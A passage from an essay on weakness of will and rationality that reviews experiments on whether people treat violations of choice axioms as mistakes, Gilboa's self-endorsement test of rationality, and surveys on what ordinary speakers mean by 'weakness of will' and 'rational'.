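Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found solid evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. The first is transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Under the second, anyone who would pick an option from a menu of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They tested the menu rule again with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that the other four rules may be too complicated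 for people to see what they did wrong, even after an explanation.

The people who left the conflict in place matter most here, because they kept both a rule and choices they had just seen violate it. Some were probably tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40 per cent at the last, although that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice cost $1, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Others may have thought the rule was good but had exceptions. Someone can let a rule make an unknown future choice and still think it gives the wrong answer in this case. So these people were inconsistent, but not necessarily akratic.

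### Gilboa's test

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that people should judge their own rationality. He counts behaviour as irrational for a person if she would want to change it after having the analysis explained to her. If she understands the explanation and is happy with what she did, her behaviour is rational for her, even if it breaks a rule that economists value. The same choice can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another.

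By this test, most of Slovic and Tversky's participants were rational to violate the sure-thing principle. About half of all the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory were irrational, but only about a third of the violations of independence were.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* with the test in mind. They thought Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd rules might have made the sensible ones look more attractive than they are, so they left the absurd rules out. They also showed the possible prizes side by side and let participants revisit all their choices, not only those that broke a rule they had endorsed.

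One of their pairs of lotteries shows why somebody might break a rule on purpose. Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The better one also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, and the worse one only 38 per cent. But the same random number decides both, and for a fifth of the numbers the better lottery pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. A person who dreads the regret of missing €30 in this way might take the worse lottery. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people did.

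Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person corrects it and ends up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if she repeats it and ends up rejecting the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional. They could classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally. This is close to the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion, and it suggests that whether violations are mistakes or intentional depends heavily on how clearly people can see the attractions of breaking the rule.

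But this classification leaves out people who keep breaking a rule they still endorse. They are the people most like Nora, and Gilboa's test is also hard to apply to them. It works best for someone who has missed something that an explanation could supply, but Nora already has the explanation in her own analysis. If the test is whether she changes what she does, she passes by keeping the appointment, and clear-headed akrasia counts as rational. If it is whether she wishes she had acted differently, she may fail, as Tenenbaum's indiscreet lawyer would. Experiments on revising choices measure what people do, so they cannot distinguish between these two readings. The acquiescence studies can't either. More than half of the 81 participants who imagined being coaches chose to kick with the odds in front of them, but that alone does not show whether they would have wanted to reverse the choice.

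Revising a choice is also an uncertain sign of understanding. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking, which used puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. The higher scorers may have seen what was wrong with the rule, or they may have been more confident in their original choices.

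A deeper objection is that people can be content with choices that look terrible. Kauppinen's Cecile accepts an hour of agony because it falls on a Tuesday, and she would not change her mind if someone explained what was wrong with her choice. Gilboa would therefore have to call her rational, and Parfit would not. Experiments can show that people choose against their own reasoning, how often they do so in a particular task, and whether they stand by the choice afterwards. They cannot settle the disagreement between Gilboa and Parfit about what would make Cecile's choice irrational, because both could accept all the findings.

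### What ordinary speakers mean

Other researchers have studied how people use the phrase "weakness of will". Holton defined it as unreasonably giving up a resolution, and claimed that this was its everyday meaning. The philosopher Alfred Mele thought that ordinary speakers also apply the phrase to people who act against their better judgment, and ran surveys to test this. Joshua May and Holton then ran their own. In *What in the World Is Weakness of Will?* (2012), they conclude that neither Mele nor Holton was quite right. They tentatively propose that the ordinary notion is a cluster, in which several features make people more willing to use the phrase. If so, asking the public whether Nora is weak-willed will not reveal which of these features they noticed.

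The word "rational" has a similar problem. In *Folk Standards of Sound Judgment* (2020), Igor Grossmann and colleagues used surveys, large collections of text and economic games to compare how people understand "rational" and "reasonable". They found that people associate being rational with abstract calculation and getting the most of what one wants, and being reasonable with attention to the circumstances and to other people. For example, people have different views of what good judgment would be in dividing money with a stranger, depending on which of the two words is used.

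This affects how we should read the acquiescence studies, in which Walco and Risen asked participants what "rational analysis" favoured. If ordinary speakers hear that as a question about calculation, a participant could answer it correctly, do the opposite, and still think he had acted reasonably. He would have gone against an analysis without going against his own view of what to do.
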